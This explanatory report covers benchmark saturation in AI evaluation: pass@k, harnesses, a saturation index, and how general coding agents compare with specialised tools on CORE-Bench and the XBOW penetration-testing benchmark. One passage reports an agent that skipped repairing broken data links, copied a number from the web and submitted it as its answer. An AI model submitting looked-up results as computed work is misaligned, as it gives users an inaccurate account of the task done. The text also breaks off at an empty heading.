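# Benchmark saturation when general-purpose coding agents catch up with specialised tools

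## Benchmarks, coding agents and specialised tools

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of a published scientific paper from the paper's code and data. Its makers declared it solved in December 2025, after Opus 4.5 scored 78% with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The same model had scored 42% with the agent they built for the test (*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*).

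Researchers have built many benchmarks to compare tools made for one job, such as proving programs correct or fixing bugs. The comparison works as long as the tools get different scores. It may stop working once a general-purpose coding agent, with no components built for the job, does as well as the best specialised tool.

### Benchmarks and automatic scoring

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. The word comes from computer purchasing, where buyers ran the same program on several machines to decide which one to buy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which covers some of this history, defines a benchmark in AI as a dataset plus a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The most common score is the *pass rate*, the share of tasks that a system completes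 under the scoring rule.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark that a computer can score without a human reader. It has 164 small programming problems. Each comes with a description of a Python function and an average of 7.7 unit tests, which are short programs that call the function with known inputs and check the output. The system being tested writes the function, and a computer runs the tests. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes, with no partial credit.

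An older method compared a program's text with a reference solution. This is a poor guide to whether the program works, because two programs can look quite different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

Larger tasks are scored on the same principle. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects, and a repair counts only if the failing tests now pass and the other tests still do. The scoring depends on the final state, regardless of what the system reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which passes only if the reservation is in the database, even if it says it has booked the flight. This kind of scoring is inexpensive and repeatable, but a grader written with one solution in mind can reject another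 that is just as good.

A benchmark score depends on the evaluation protocol, the tuning done before the test and the resources available to the system, as well as on the system itself and the tasks. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) lists the first three factors for a different field, but they apply here too. If any of them is left out when a score is published, two results that look comparable may not be.

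### Pass@1 and pass@k

Language models generate output partly at random, so the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and *pass@k* is the share solved in at least one of k attempts.

A hypothetical system attempts each of a benchmark's two tasks ten times. It solves one task three times and never solves the other, so pass@1 is 30% on the first task, 0% on the second and 15% overall. Pass@2 is the chance that at least one of two attempts drawn at random from the ten succeeds. For the first task, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain only failures and the other 24 contain at least one success, so pass@2 is about 53% on that task and 27% overall.

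In general, if c out of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate that Chen and colleagues use is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks. There is a tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, but it comes out too low on average (51% instead of 53% in the example).

The two measures can differ widely. The model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. Three of the problems show why. The model's chances of solving them in a single attempt were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With a hundred independent attempts, it is practically certain to solve the first two at least once and has about a 39% chance of solving the third.

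A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt is correct. When Chen and colleagues used the unit tests to select from a hundred attempts, a further-trained version of their model solved 77.5% of the problems. When they selected the attempt that the model rated most probable, it solved 44.5%. The n in the pass@k formula must also count separate attempts, so ten tests run on one program count as one attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases as n.

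### Models, harnesses and agents

In this report, a *model* is a large language model. By itself, it can only respond with text and cannot open a file or run a program. The *harness* is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools, and repeatedly carries out its actions and returns the results.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. The loop can run for hundreds of rounds and ends when the model gives a final answer.

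An *agent* is the model and the harness together. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, write this as an equation, agent = model + harness, and take apart the source code of eleven harnesses. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and the means to start further agents. At the other extreme, Mini-SWE-Agent is about 100 lines of Python with a single tool, the command line. (Some authors write "scaffold" for harness. An *evaluation harness* is a different thing, the software that puts an agent through a benchmark's tasks and records the results.)

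A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and some leaderboards now present it that way. Snorkel AI's leaderboard for a code quality benchmark has separate columns for model and harness, with entries such as GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code.

### A coding agent at work

A *general-purpose coding agent* is a model in a harness that reads files and writes, runs and revises code, with nothing built for one domain. Claude Code and Codex are examples. "General" here has the fairly strict sense that *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) adopts in its experiments, where the same agent is used unchanged for different kinds of task.

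If a programmer tells Claude Code to fix failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, rather than following a programmed order.

A real run gives a better feel for it. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, gave GPT-5.4 in Codex the code and data behind a machine-learning paper and asked for the paper's AUC, a number that measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones. The agent had a README file to go on, but no recipe for installing and running the code. The run took 69 messages, and its decisive part went like this:

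1. The agent ran the demo script that came with the code.
2. The script crashed. PyTorch, the machine-learning library it relied on, had tried to start 16 helper processes to load the data. Such processes communicate through special files called sockets, and the operating system allows a socket's path at most 108 bytes. The agent's working folder lay so deep in the file system that the path was too long.
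3. The agent worked out that this limit was the cause.
4. It changed one setting, the number of helper processes, from 16 to 0, so that the main program would load the data itself.
5. It ran the script again. This time the script finished, and the agent had the right answer.

A coding agent writes its own script when no existing one does what the task needs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had to recover a result from a figure. Without looking at the plot, it found and ran the two scripts that produced the figure's data, then computed the group averages with its own code.

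The same model can pass a task in one harness and fail it in another. Nadgir and colleagues also ran the AUC task with GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, the harness made for the benchmark, and that run failed. The links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. Instead of repairing them, the agent searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experimental condition. With Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, CORE-Agent passed, while Claude Code computed the right number but ran out of time before submitting it. Results from this one task provide little evidence about which harness is better.

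Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, distinguish coding agents from other agents by where their tools come from. A simple banking agent has a fixed set of functions, such as reading a balance or transferring money, with built-in safeguards. A coding agent writes its own scripts as it goes, so it can use software that nobody has prepared for it. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on the business-management system of a fictional company, with a harness that offered only a command line. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier.

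Harder tasks exposed a limit of the agent's loop of running code and reading the errors, which helps only with mistakes that cause errors. When told to order only from American vendors, the agent wrote a script that searched the vendors' names for words like "American" and "Northern", although the database had a field for the country. The script ran without errors, so the loop did not reveal the mistake.

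### Specialised tools

A *specialised tool* is a system whose model, harness or procedure someone built for one kind of task.

Sometimes the model itself is specialised. Chen and colleagues made their 2021 model, Codex, by training a GPT model on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public repositories. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) GPT-3, the general model of the day, solved none of the HumanEval problems. Every leading general model now writes code, so the skill no longer requires a specialised model.

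A developer can also set the procedure in advance. Agentless, one of the systems that Barbaste and colleagues survey, resolves bug reports by locating the fault, repairing it and validating the repair, always in that order. The model does the work within each step but does not choose which step comes next.

*DomAgent* (Wang, 2026) describes a specialised tool, a coding agent with an added retrieval module, for industrial fields from which general models have seen little or no code. The module looks up the field's concepts and examples of earlier solutions and supplies them to the model. Wang tested it on truck software.

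MetaGPT, another system in the survey, splits the work among several agents with fixed roles, including product manager, architect and engineer.

A specialised agent can differ only slightly from a general-purpose one. CORE-Agent is a modified version of AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. In *CORE-Bench*, Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) added hints about mistakes they had seen AutoGPT make and a check that the answer file had the right format. The changes took a few days and, with GPT-4o, raised the pass rate on the hardest tasks from 6.7% to 21.5%.

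### Why evaluators want scores to differ

People first ran benchmarks to decide what to buy, and they still often use them to choose a tool. *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics* (2024) describes an analyst who needs a method that suits a particular dataset. If the ten best methods all score 97%, the analyst may as well choose among them by price.

Researchers want benchmarks to provide evidence that their ideas work. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) observes that it is not unusual for them to rest the significance of a new technique on its benchmark results. According to *Building a continuous benchmarking ecosystem in bioinformatics*, journals and funding bodies want the methods they publish or pay for to meet a high standard and not to duplicate one another needlessly. But to credit an idea with a result, researchers have to hold the rest of the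 system fixed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) includes such a comparison on CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% in the specialised CORE-Agent harness and 35.6% in a general-purpose one. Because the model was the same, it is reasonable to credit the specialised harness with the difference of seven tasks out of 45.

Benchmarks also record progress. According to Ivanov and colleagues, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49% to 78% during 2025. A benchmark can only keep recording progress while the top systems still have room to improve their scores.

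Evaluators can also use a benchmark to notice when systems have gained an ability, and many systems scoring near the top is the sign to look for. The CORE-Bench team had planned for this by holding back a second set of papers until an agent passed 80%. When Claude Code did so, the team announced that it would open this set and start testing agents on real-world papers at a large scale.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score near the maximum. Its scores then show that machines can do the job, but they no longer help people choose a tool, credit an idea or follow progress. If one of the top systems is a general-purpose coding agent, a specialised tool's high score also no longer shows that its specialised machinery adds anything, because the agent scores as high without it. That machinery may still improve the quality of the work, lower its price or help with tasks harder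 than those in the benchmark, but the pass rate cannot show whether it does.

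## What saturation is and how it is measured

Researchers define benchmark saturation in different ways. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses two criteria: a best score above 90%, and the disappearance of any spread in scores among models of the same period. These can conflict. If the top systems score 91%, 95% and 99% on a benchmark with thousands of tasks, they all exceed 90% but are still easy to rank. If they all score 40%, there is no spread, but most of the tasks remain unsolved.

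Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, combine the two ideas. By their definition, a benchmark is *saturated* when it meets both of these conditions:

- The top systems' scores are statistically alike, meaning that the gaps between them are small enough to be due to chance.
- Those scores are close to the ceiling, the highest score that correct work can obtain.

The definition concerns the best systems at a given date. Weaker systems may still get very different scores on a saturated benchmark, so it remains useful for comparing them.

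### Stagnation, human-level scores, contamination and mastery

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark *stagnated* if the top systems are tied well below the ceiling. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a simple model of how this can happen, in which a task separates the best systems only if it is close to the limit of what they can do. Suppose every top system can solve 40 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and none can solve the other 60. They all score 40%, and they stay tied until one of them solves another task. Noisy evaluation or flaws in the benchmark can also produce a tie.

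A stagnated benchmark can become useful again if a new kind of model outscores the existing ones, whereas on a saturated benchmark even a much better system can score only slightly higher.

Some authors call a benchmark saturated once a system matches human scores on it. Akhtar and colleagues reject this criterion, partly because good human baselines are often unavailable. A benchmark can also still distinguish between systems that have passed human level. For example, if skilled people average 80% on a large benchmark and two systems score 85% and 95%, the benchmark can still rank the two systems.

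*Contamination*, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, is one possible cause of high scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats it as a separate problem from saturation. A benchmark can have either problem without the other. If only one of the top systems had seen the answers in training, contamination could even widen the gap between their scores.

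Saturation can also mean that systems have mastered the task. Whether it does depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, which is how well its score measures the ability it is said to measure. Akhtar and colleagues see saturation of a valid benchmark as a sign of real progress. If a benchmark's tasks are too few or too narrow, systems may have weaknesses that it cannot reveal.

Equal scores do not imply equal ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment that divided tasks from existing benchmarks into easy ones, which the three best earlier models had all solved, and harder ones. For each newer model, the researchers kept only the transcripts of easy tasks it had solved, so every model had a perfect score. A language model then compared the transcripts in pairs, and the researchers used the results to predict how well each model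 would do on the harder tasks.

Across 16 models, the squared error of these predictions was less than a fifth of the squared error from predicting the earlier models' average for every model. So the models differed in ability, and the differences were visible in how they solved tasks that they all got right. The method is not yet dependable. When the researchers calibrated it on models from late 2024, it underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025.

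A benchmark's disappearance from developers' reports is weak evidence that it is saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU and MATH-500, older tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Several models score above 90% on MMLU, but a developer may also drop a benchmark for cost or strategic reasons.

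### How much of a gap is chance

To decide whether two scores are statistically alike, an evaluator needs to know how much they could vary by luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of tasks that its makers could have chosen. A different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. For tasks with a pass or fail result, it is

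SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. If a system passes 95% of 500 tasks, the standard error is about 1 percentage point. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, which here gives a range from about 93.1% to 96.9%.

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 times this standard error.

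Scores on small benchmarks can vary a lot by chance. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's CORE-Bench comparison, the specialised harness led by seven tasks out of 45, which is only about 1.5 standard errors by these formulas.

### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues use the same ingredients to build a *saturation index*, a number from 0 to 1 that rises as the top scores bunch together. It compares the first score on a leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth, s₅. They chose five because most of their leaderboards listed only about five to seven recent, highly capable models. The calculation has four steps:

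1. Estimate the standard error of each score, using a reduced number of tasks, n_eff: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff), where n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of n.
2. Combine the two into the standard error of the difference: SE_Δ = √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²).
3. Express the gap in standard errors: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE_Δ.
4. Convert it to the index: index = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues divide the scale into five bins. The last column of this table gives the limits of each bin as values of R.

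| Saturation | Index | R |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.9 or more | up to 0.32 |
| High | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Moderate | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.60 to 1.10 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.3 | 1.10 to 2.15 |
| Very low | below 0.01 | above 2.15 |

For example, suppthe first system scores 95% and the fifth 93% on a benchmark with 500 tasks. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the formula uses 22.4 as the number of tasks. The standard errors are then 4.6 points for the first score and 5.4 for the fifth, which combine to 7.1 points. The 2-point gap gives an R of about 0.28 and an index of about 0.92, which is very high.

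With the same scores and tasks but n_eff set to the full 500, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.5 points. R rises to about 1.33, and the index drops to about 0.17, which is low.

### Why the number of tasks matters so much

The benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. Using the full count would give the largest benchmarks tiny standard errors, so they would hardly ever be classed as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the count to moderate this effect, as a practical compromise rather than an estimate of how many independent tasks a benchmark contains.

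Tasks from a common source tend to be easy or hard together, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. To estimate how many unrelated tasks would provide the same information, survey statisticians divide the total number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks from each source and ρ measures how strongly results from the same source resemble one another. Qiu (2026) measured this effect on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*.

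One was GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. There ρ was 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. The square-root rule gives 10. The other was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. Results within a project were much less alike than results within a template, and Qiu found that 40 tasks from only two projects were equivalent to about 26 tasks drawn at random. The square-root rule would give about 6. So the rule is roughly right for a heavily templated benchmark but gives far too low a number for SWE-bench Verified.

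Still, there is a good reason not to use the full count with this index. The 1.96 threshold is meant for two systems chosen in advance, whereas the first and fifth are the extremes of a group. If five systems had equal ability and their scores varied independently by chance, the best and worst would differ by about 1.6 standard errors on average. With the full count, a gap of that size gives an index of about 0.07, which is in the low bin even though the systems are equally able. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, the square-root rule gives an index of about 0.89 for the same gap.

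The next table shows how much this choice changes the index. The first index is the one Akhtar and colleagues report, and the second uses the same formulas with the full number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
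| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

All five benchmarks change bins, and MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench move by three bins. Akhtar and colleagues ran a similar check on all 60 of their benchmarks. Only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same bin when they switched to the full count, 14 (23.3%) when they ignored the number of tasks, and 29 (48.3%) when they compared the first score with the third instead of the fifth.

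The ranking of the benchmarks was much steadier, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore safer for judging which of two benchmarks has the more tightly bunched top scores than for declaring either one saturated.

The names of the bins can also mislead. An R of 1.96 corresponds to an index of only 0.02, so a benchmark can have "low" saturation even when its top systems do not differ significantly by the index's own standard error. This happens with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts, where the gap of 11.4 points is 1.23 standard errors under the square-root rule. Akhtar and colleagues still conclude that it separates the top models well. Their conclusion is sensible because the gap is almost nine standard errors with the full count of 2,500 questions, but their own significance test would not support it.

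### A high index does not mean high scores

Suppose the first and fifth systems on the 500-task benchmark score 24% and 22% instead of 95% and 93%. The index rises to about 0.975, although the best system fails 76% of the tasks.

Akhtar and colleagues have no independent measurement of each benchmark's ceiling, so they use the highest observed score instead. This puts the best system at the ceiling by definition. The index therefore tests whether the top systems are tied, and it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they interpret LiveBench's index of 0.99, with top scores around 79%, as stagnation.

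To tell the two apart, an evaluator also needs the best score and a rough estimate of the highest possible score, which grading errors can push below 100%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) plots the index against the best score for several kinds of benchmark. The mathematics benchmarks with high indices all had best scores close to 100%. Most of the writing benchmarks also had high indices, but their best scores were far below the maximum.

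Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on taste, which no model can infer from the prompt. If so, the highest achievable scores on these benchmarks are low, and the top systems may already be close to them. Alternatively, current models may share a weakness that later ones will overcome, but the index would be the same in both cases.

Oddly, the index is also lower near the ceiling for the same gap. On 500 tasks, scores of 51% and 49% give an index of 0.98, but scores of 100% and 98% give 0.63, which is only moderate. This is because s(1 − s), the quantity under the square root, is largest at 50% and shrinks to zero at 100%. A two-point gap is stronger evidence of a real difference when both scores are extreme, but this means the index tends to fall where saturation occurs.

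The standard-error formula also becomes unreliable there, especially on small benchmarks. If a system passes all 20 tasks of a benchmark, its standard error is zero, even though it might fail other tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results with known true pass rates. With 100 tasks, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width even when a system passes every task.

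### How many tasks it takes to separate 95% from 93%

The standard formula can also be turned around to find how large a benchmark has to be. For a difference between 95% and 93% to reach 1.96 standard errors, the number of independent tasks must be at least

n = 1.96² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 1,080

That is more than twice the size of SWE-bench Verified or MATH-500. (If the square-root rule were a true description of the noise, it would take about 1.2 million tasks.)

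Even 1,080 tasks are too few for a new benchmark to detect a two-point gap reliably. If the true gap is two points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time, and then it will not be significant. To detect the gap four times out of five, the benchmark needs about 2,200 tasks. Miller does a similar calculation for a three-point gap, under somewhat different assumptions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

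These figures treat the two scores as independent, as if each system had attempted a different set of tasks. Systems usually attempt the same tasks, so an evaluator who has the results for each task can compare the systems task by task. Say system A passes 475 of 500 tasks and system B passes 465. If A solved ten tasks that B missed, and B solved none that A missed, equally good systems would produce a split that one-sided about once in 500 times. If A alone solved 30 tasks and B alone solved 20, the scores would still be 95% and 93%, but equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

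The saturation index uses only the total scores, so it is the same in both cases.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) used more than a hundred thousand pairs of models to test how much a paired comparison helps in practice. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores was about equal to the variance of a single model's score, which is about half what the formula for independent scores assumes. By this rule of thumb, around 540 tasks would be enough to make the gap between 95% and 93% significant.

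Repeated runs help further, because they average out the randomness in a model's answers. Wang calculated that on HumanEval's 164 problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Models that appear tied on a leaderboard may therefore differ significantly when these methods are applied to the same tasks.

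The opposite error, treating a chance difference as real, is also common. Readers of a leaderboard compare many systems at once, so a few gaps will look significant by luck. *evalci* (2026) reports that, in a reanalysis of one public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

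### What Akhtar and colleagues found in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language model benchmarks. They gathered candidates from 61 reports by major developers and from highly cited papers, then kept those with text-only tasks, clear scoring rules and sufficiently recent leaderboards. For each benchmark, they recorded properties such as its age and size, how its makers wrote the tasks and whether the test data were public.

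The index was 0.7 or above for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 0.9 or above for 14 of those. Akhtar and colleagues say that nearly half of the benchmarks exhibit saturation. The index does not measure how close the scores are to the ceiling, so the 29 include stagnated benchmarks such as LiveBench. It is more exact to say that nearly half had closely bunched top scores, as measured by the square-root rule.

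They then looked for benchmark properties associated with a high index. In a regression that included the properties together, the most consistent predictors were the benchmark's age and the size of its test set.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% had an index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, and Ulurmak and Kurban call it suggestive. It also does not establish a cause. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually tune their models to any fixed test, but older benchmarks may also be easier because their makers designed them for weaker models.

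Larger test sets had lower indices, partly because the formula gives a lower index when there are more tasks. If the benchmark in the worked example had 2,000 tasks instead of 500, the same scores of 95% and 93% would give an index of 0.85 instead of 0.92, moving the benchmark from the very high bin to the high one. More tasks do make it possible to detect smaller differences, but the finding does not show that larger benchmarks keep the top scores further apart.

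Many benchmark makers keep their test data private so that models cannot train on the answers. The study found that private and public benchmarks had similar indices, but only four of the 60 were private. With so few, it could have missed even a substantial benefit from privacy, so Akhtar and colleagues go too far when they reject the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. Their advice that makers should not rely on secrecy alone is easier to defend.

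The result for open-ended answers is better supported. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between 28 benchmarks with closed answers and 31 open-ended ones of similar age, although one might expect multiple-choice benchmarks to saturate sooner because a model can guess or eliminate options. Multilingual benchmarks had lower indices than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

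Akhtar and colleagues state in their abstract that expert curation affects a benchmark's resilience to saturation, but the more cautious account in the body of the paper fits their data better. They report there that benchmarks written by experts had lower saturation than others of comparable age, and add that age remains a confounding factor because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. They also do not list curation among the most consistent predictors in their regression.

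All these results depend on which models appeared on the leaderboards when the team collected the scores. For MATH-500, the top five included o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4, all from 2025. If developers no longer publish results on a benchmark, its top five and its index may stay the same for years, regardless of what newer systems could score.

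## What counts as catching up with a specialised tool

A penetration tester looks for weaknesses in a computer system by trying to break into it with the owner's permission. XBOW is a benchmark for AI systems that do this work. It has 104 practice web applications, each with a deliberate weakness and a hidden piece of text called a flag. An AI system passes a task by finding the flag.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) reported that a specialised tool, MAPTA, passed 76.9% of the tasks with GPT-5. Six months later, *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reported 85% for another specialised tool, PentestGPT V2, with GPT-5.2. The newer tool appears to be about 8 percentage points better.

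In a July 2026 study, however, researchers ran Codex on the same benchmark with nothing added for security work. Codex passed 67.3% of the tasks with GPT-5 and 79.8% with GPT-5.2, so changing the model alone raised its pass rate by 12.5 percentage points. When each specialised tool was compared with Codex on the same model, MAPTA led by 9.6 points and PentestGPT V2 by only 5.2.

A tool released with a newer model can beat an older tool without being better designed. The same problem affects comparisons that the newer tool loses. *AWE* (2026) compares its own tool's 51.9% on XBOW, using Claude Sonnet 4, with MAPTA's published 76.9%, using GPT-5. Both the tool and the model differ, so the 25-point gap does not show which tool is better designed. Codex's score rose by just as much when the researchers switched it from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

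### A fair comparison

A general-purpose coding agent has *caught up* with a specialised tool on a benchmark if it does about as well as the tool when both have the same model, tasks, information and budget. This can happen on a benchmark that is far from saturated, for example if both score 33%.

A general-purpose agent does "about as well" as a specialised tool if the data rule out a lead larger than a stated margin. This is a better test than whether the difference is statistically insignificant, because on a small benchmark even a large difference may be insignificant. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, apply the margin test to three general-purpose harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-Agent. They ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, twice in each harness on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and could rule out any difference larger than 3.2 points.

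A claim that an agent has caught up with a specialised tool also needs a measure. The agent might match the tool's success rate in a single attempt, match the number of tasks the tool solves over several attempts, or do the work as cheaply. On XBOW, whether an agent has caught up depends on which of these is used.

### Model, agent loop and specialised machinery

A specialised tool's score comes from the model, the general agent loop and the specialised machinery, such as a planner or a database of domain knowledge. A plain baseline has only the model and the loop, so it serves as the control.

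Developers often use a different control, a stripped-down version of their own tool. PentestGPT V2's developers started with GPT-5.2, a raw command line and simple prompting, which passed 54% of XBOW. They then added the parts of their tool one at a time:

- A layer of structured security tools raised the score to 68%.
- A planner that estimates how promising each line of work is, and abandons the poor ones, raised it to 77%.
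- A memory that stores discovered facts outside the conversation raised it to 85%.

The specialised tool scores 31 points higher than its stripped-down version. But Codex scored 79.8% with GPT-5.2, so a well-made general agent can come within about 5 points of the full tool without any of the specialised parts. The comparison with the stripped-down version shows that these parts improve the tool, but not that users need it, because they could use Codex rather than a raw command line.

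The same developers also ran four older specialised tools with GPT-5.2, and these scored between 50% and 61%. Plain Codex beat the best of them by about 19 points, which makes PentestGPT V2's 24-point lead over the same tool less impressive.

Simple controls are older than today's coding agents. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) includes two baselines for HumanEval that mostly just let GPT-4 try again when an attempt failed. They passed 92% and 93% of the problems, and the whole benchmark cost about $2.50 to run.

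### The architecture residual

The July 2026 researchers call the difference between a specialised tool and its plain baseline the *architecture residual*:

residual = P − C

Here P is the specialised tool's published pass rate and C is the plain baseline's average single-attempt pass rate with the same model, or the closest one available. They interpret it on this scale:

| Residual (points) | Interpretation |
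|---|---|
| 0 or below | The plain agent matches or beats the specialised tool |
| Above 0, up to 5 | The two are practically comparable |
| Above 5, up to 15 | The specialised design may help, and needs closer analysis |
| Above 15 | The specialised design gives a substantial advantage |

MAPTA's 9.6 and PentestGPT V2's 5.2 both fall in the third band. The band limits are conventions, and they do not account for how much room the plain baseline leaves. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex passes 92.3% of XBOW, so even a perfect specialised tool could have a residual of at most 7.7 points, which is too low for the top band.

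One way to allow for this is to measure the share of the plain agent's failures that the tool eliminates. Codex with GPT-5 failed 32.7% of the tasks, and MAPTA's residual of 9.6 points is 29% of that. With GPT-5.2 it failed 20.2%, and PentestGPT V2's residual of 5.2 points is 26% of that. The residual almost halved, but the share of failures eliminated hardly changed. A falling residual near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence that specialised tools are losing their value.

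### The XBOW experiments

The researchers needed a strong general-purpose baseline, because a weak one would make the specialised tools look better than they are. They ran three general-purpose agents (Codex, OpenCode and Pi) with the same model, budget and scoring rule, and chose the best. They then tested whether security-specific prompts improved it, and after that gave it newer models. They ran each of the seven set-ups twice on all 104 tasks.

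| Agent and model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average pass rate | Solved at least once | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 53.4% | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 50.0% | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 58.7% | 68 | $32.81 |
| Codex, GPT-5, whole-system security prompt | 60 | 68 | 61.5% | 75 | $32.28 |
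| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 79.8% | 92 | $50.49 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 92.3% | 99 | $69.53 |

The size of the residual depends heavily on the choice of plain agent. MAPTA's would be 23.5 points against OpenCode and 26.9 against Pi, both in the top band. Codex's lead over each of these agents was statistically significant in the first run, but it may partly reflect the choice of model, since OpenAI makes both Codex and GPT-5 and the study tested no other company's models.

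Both security prompts lowered the score and raised the cost. The drop of 6 to 9 points could be partly luck, since there were only two runs of each, but nothing suggests that the prompts helped. Telling the agent how to do security work evidently does not have the same effect as building a good tool for it.

Codex with GPT-5.5 passed more tasks than PentestGPT V2, which scored 91% with its best model, Claude Opus 4.5. Because the models differ, this comparison can't isolate the specialised tool's contribution, though it does show how soon a newer model can overtake such a tool's headline score. GPT-5.5 had a budget of up to $5 per task, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5. But it solved 89 tasks for no more than $0.75 each, so the larger budget explains only a small part of the gain.

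Contamination could explain some of the improvement. The flags are random, so a model cannot have memorised them, but the benchmark is public and a newer model may have learned how its tasks work. This is another reason to compare tools on the same model, since the plain baseline would then have the same advantage.

### What the two residuals can bear

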